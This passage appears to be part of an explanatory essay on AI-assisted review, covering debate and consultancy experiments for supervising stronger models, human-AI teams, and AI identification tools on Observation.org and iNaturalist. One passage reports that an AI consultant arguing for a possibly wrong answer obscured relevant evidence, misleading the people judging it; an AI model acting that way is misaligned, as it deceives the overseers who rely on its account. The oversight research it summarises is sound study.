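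Escalating from one AI model to another has the same weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried this with Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities without written reasoning. They passed its least confident verdicts to language models that cost at least 16 times as much. Even with the best possible cut-offs, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, whereas independent judges would have repeated about half. Some of these errors may only reflect differences in how people and models use a rating scale, since most of the AI judges gave lower ratings than people did, but adding a second model won't show whether the models are wrong or merely stricter.

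### Helping people judge a system that knows more

People may catch mistakes that AI reviewers share, but few people are experts. Researchers have tested whether non-experts can supervise a more capable system if AI helps them. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong.

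*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the early experiments on debate. In 2023 and 2024, judges who answered questions about a text they couldn't see did better with two debaters than with one consultant. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text, so debate had helped partly by bringing out evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when people judged a consultant's answer, many of their mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

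The most recent large experiment with people had more encouraging but modest results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

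| What people received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a weighted vote in small groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but the debate group was too small to be sure that its final accuracy was better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages suggest that it had about 92 people. The group also started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Unlike the retina specialists' discussions, talking the debate over with other participants didn't improve answers further, perhaps because none of the participants knew the subject.

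People's confidence helped identify which answers needed an expert. Among people who had read a debate and were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. But if an organisation sent all the other answers to an expert, the expert would have to review almost three-quarters of the cases, and a quarter of the confident answers would still be wrong.

AI judges benefited less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models were more accurate without a debate than people were with one, so the AI models were the better reviewers for these questions, though relying on them may bring shared errors.

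Elasky and colleagues suggest when debate is useful. They had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but an organisation can test both conditions on its own cases before it uses debate.

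### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

AI assistance can make people more accurate without making them better supervisors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. Most of the gain therefore came from accepting correct answers that an organisation could have got from the model alone.

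The same experiment shows how hard it is to choose which cases people should see. Across the full test, the model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and a majority of the human participants was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

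Other teams did much better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people who answered questions with two AI systems were right 81.7% of the time. The people alone got just over a third right, and picking the best AI system for each question would have got about three-quarters right. But only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both systems' suggestions, so the people were mainly useful for choosing between the two.

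*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports the closest thing to successful supervision. A court can grant a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, but someone must first check that the claim meets a list of legal requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than reviewers or the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. It may have helped that reviewers could check each requirement against the documents, which someone identifying a fly from a blurred photograph can't do.

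*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) suggests that such results differ because the benefit of assistance depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has, as well as on how accurate the AI is. If both rely on the same wing pattern, their agreement adds little, but a person who doesn't realise this will treat it as a second piece of evidence. People may also trust the AI too little. In one experiment, assistance raised workers' accuracy by 21 points, although they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the AI alone was still more accurate than the team. Under these conditions, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

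### Automatic approval on Observation.org

Nature platforms already have to make these choices every day. Observation.org lets image-recognition software approve easy records, which leaves validators more time for the difficult ones. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, given how many photographs of common species people upload.

The risk is that some records only look easy. Suppose the software approves 10,000 photographs as a common butterfly, but 100 of them show a rare lookalike it doesn't recognise. The approvals are 99% correct, yet all 100 records of the rare species have been recorded as the common one. If the observers also took the name from the software, no person has identified the butterfly, and the software's approval would only repeat its own suggestion, as in Pl@ntNet's experiments in letting its model vote.

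Validators can find such errors by checking a random sample of approved records without seeing the approved name. A platform could also withhold automatic approval from species with known lookalikes. That would catch confusions experts already know, and the random sample could reveal new ones.

### iNaturalist's generative AI project

iNaturalist has tried to create more people who can identify species. On 10 June 2025 it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to build generative AI tools. Its vision model could suggest a name but not explain it, and iNaturalist wanted to use identifiers' past comments to tell people how to recognise a species and separate it from similar ones.

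Many volunteers were furious. According to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*, they objected to the energy and water that generative AI uses, expected it to invent false identification tips, and feared it would devalue taxonomists' work. Some said they would delete their accounts. In the forum thread *What is this*, a user complained that iNaturalist hadn't consulted the community and claimed, without giving a number, that many people were already leaving. Another wrote that almost nobody would mind a tool that only found other people's helpful comments, because it couldn't make anything up.

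iNaturalist apologised for communicating poorly. It promised not to replace human identification, not to give Google special access to users' data, and to drop the tool if it proved unhelpful or harmed the quality of the data. Some users remained unconvinced, since the promises left it unclear whether the generative AI would go ahead.

On 3 December 2025 iNaturalist (2025) released a small demo, separate from the main site, with identification tips for about 150 species. The organisation started with 1.27 million remarks and comments by 28 prolific identifiers and four staff members who had agreed to take part. After removing short comments and those on observations without a species name, it kept species with at least 50 comments from at least three people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then summarised the comments, and each summary linked to its sources so that readers could check it. Users could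 vote on the summaries and the comments, and staff planned to use the votes in later versions.

The links address part of the worry about invented tips. A comment that is true in one place can still be wrong in another, which is a harder problem. One contributor mostly identifies common garter snakes on the Californian coast, where the snakes have red heads, and those comments don't fit the snakes of eastern North America. Some users wanted an expert to review every summary before publication, which would add to the experts' workload.

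The rule of 50 comments from three people also limits how far this approach can spread expertise. It keeps out summaries based on one person's opinion, but it selects species that several active identifiers already know and discuss. A coral that only one specialist can name will probably never qualify, although written advice would be most valuable for such species. Votes on a summary also don't show whether its readers identify the species better. iNaturalist could test that by giving the same photographs to people with and without the tips.

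A separate iNaturalist tool, which searches and sorts identification tips, is closer to what some critics had asked for. But in *New search and sort tool for identifying*, one user called it a "bolt-on" to old comments and another preferred proper identification guides.

### Volunteers can stop

Every method in which experts check AI outputs depends on the experts continuing to do it. Nobody on iNaturalist is obliged to, and one user responded to the plans for the demo by saying that reading about AI being better and faster made them less motivated to make identifications. They also feared spending their time correcting a program instead of talking to people.

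In the December 2025 survey of identifiers with at least 2,000 identifications, the biggest complaint was poor evidence, such as photographs too blurred to identify, WA Naturalists' Club reports. People also felt overwhelmed by the number of observations, saw too few others sharing the work, and disliked spending time on the vision model's wrong suggestions. Even so, the most common rating for how much they enjoyed identifying was 8 out of 10. People who had already given up are unlikely to have answered, so the survey probably overstates how enjoyable identifying is.

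In *Blog Post Discussion*, one identifier wrote that they had reduced their identifying to a minimum, partly because an observer with no idea what they had found could agree with the name someone else suggested and get Research Grade. Another wrote that the large number of notifications drives some identifiers away altogether.

A third user noticed that about 230 respondents a year joined between 2020 and 2023, but only 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. This is weak evidence that iNaturalist is running short of new identifiers, because recent members have had less time to reach 2,000 identifications. A better test would compare how many of each year's new members reached that number within, say, two years.

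Escalating disputes can make experts' work less pleasant. People often disagree about a photograph because it shows too little, so the expert's queue will contain many of the blurred pictures that identifiers complained about most. For these, the expert can only say that the species can't be identified. The cheaper reviewers can keep many of them out of the queue if they can mark a photograph as unidentifiable. The random check of agreed cases may be a welcome change, since most of those photographs will show something the expert can identify.
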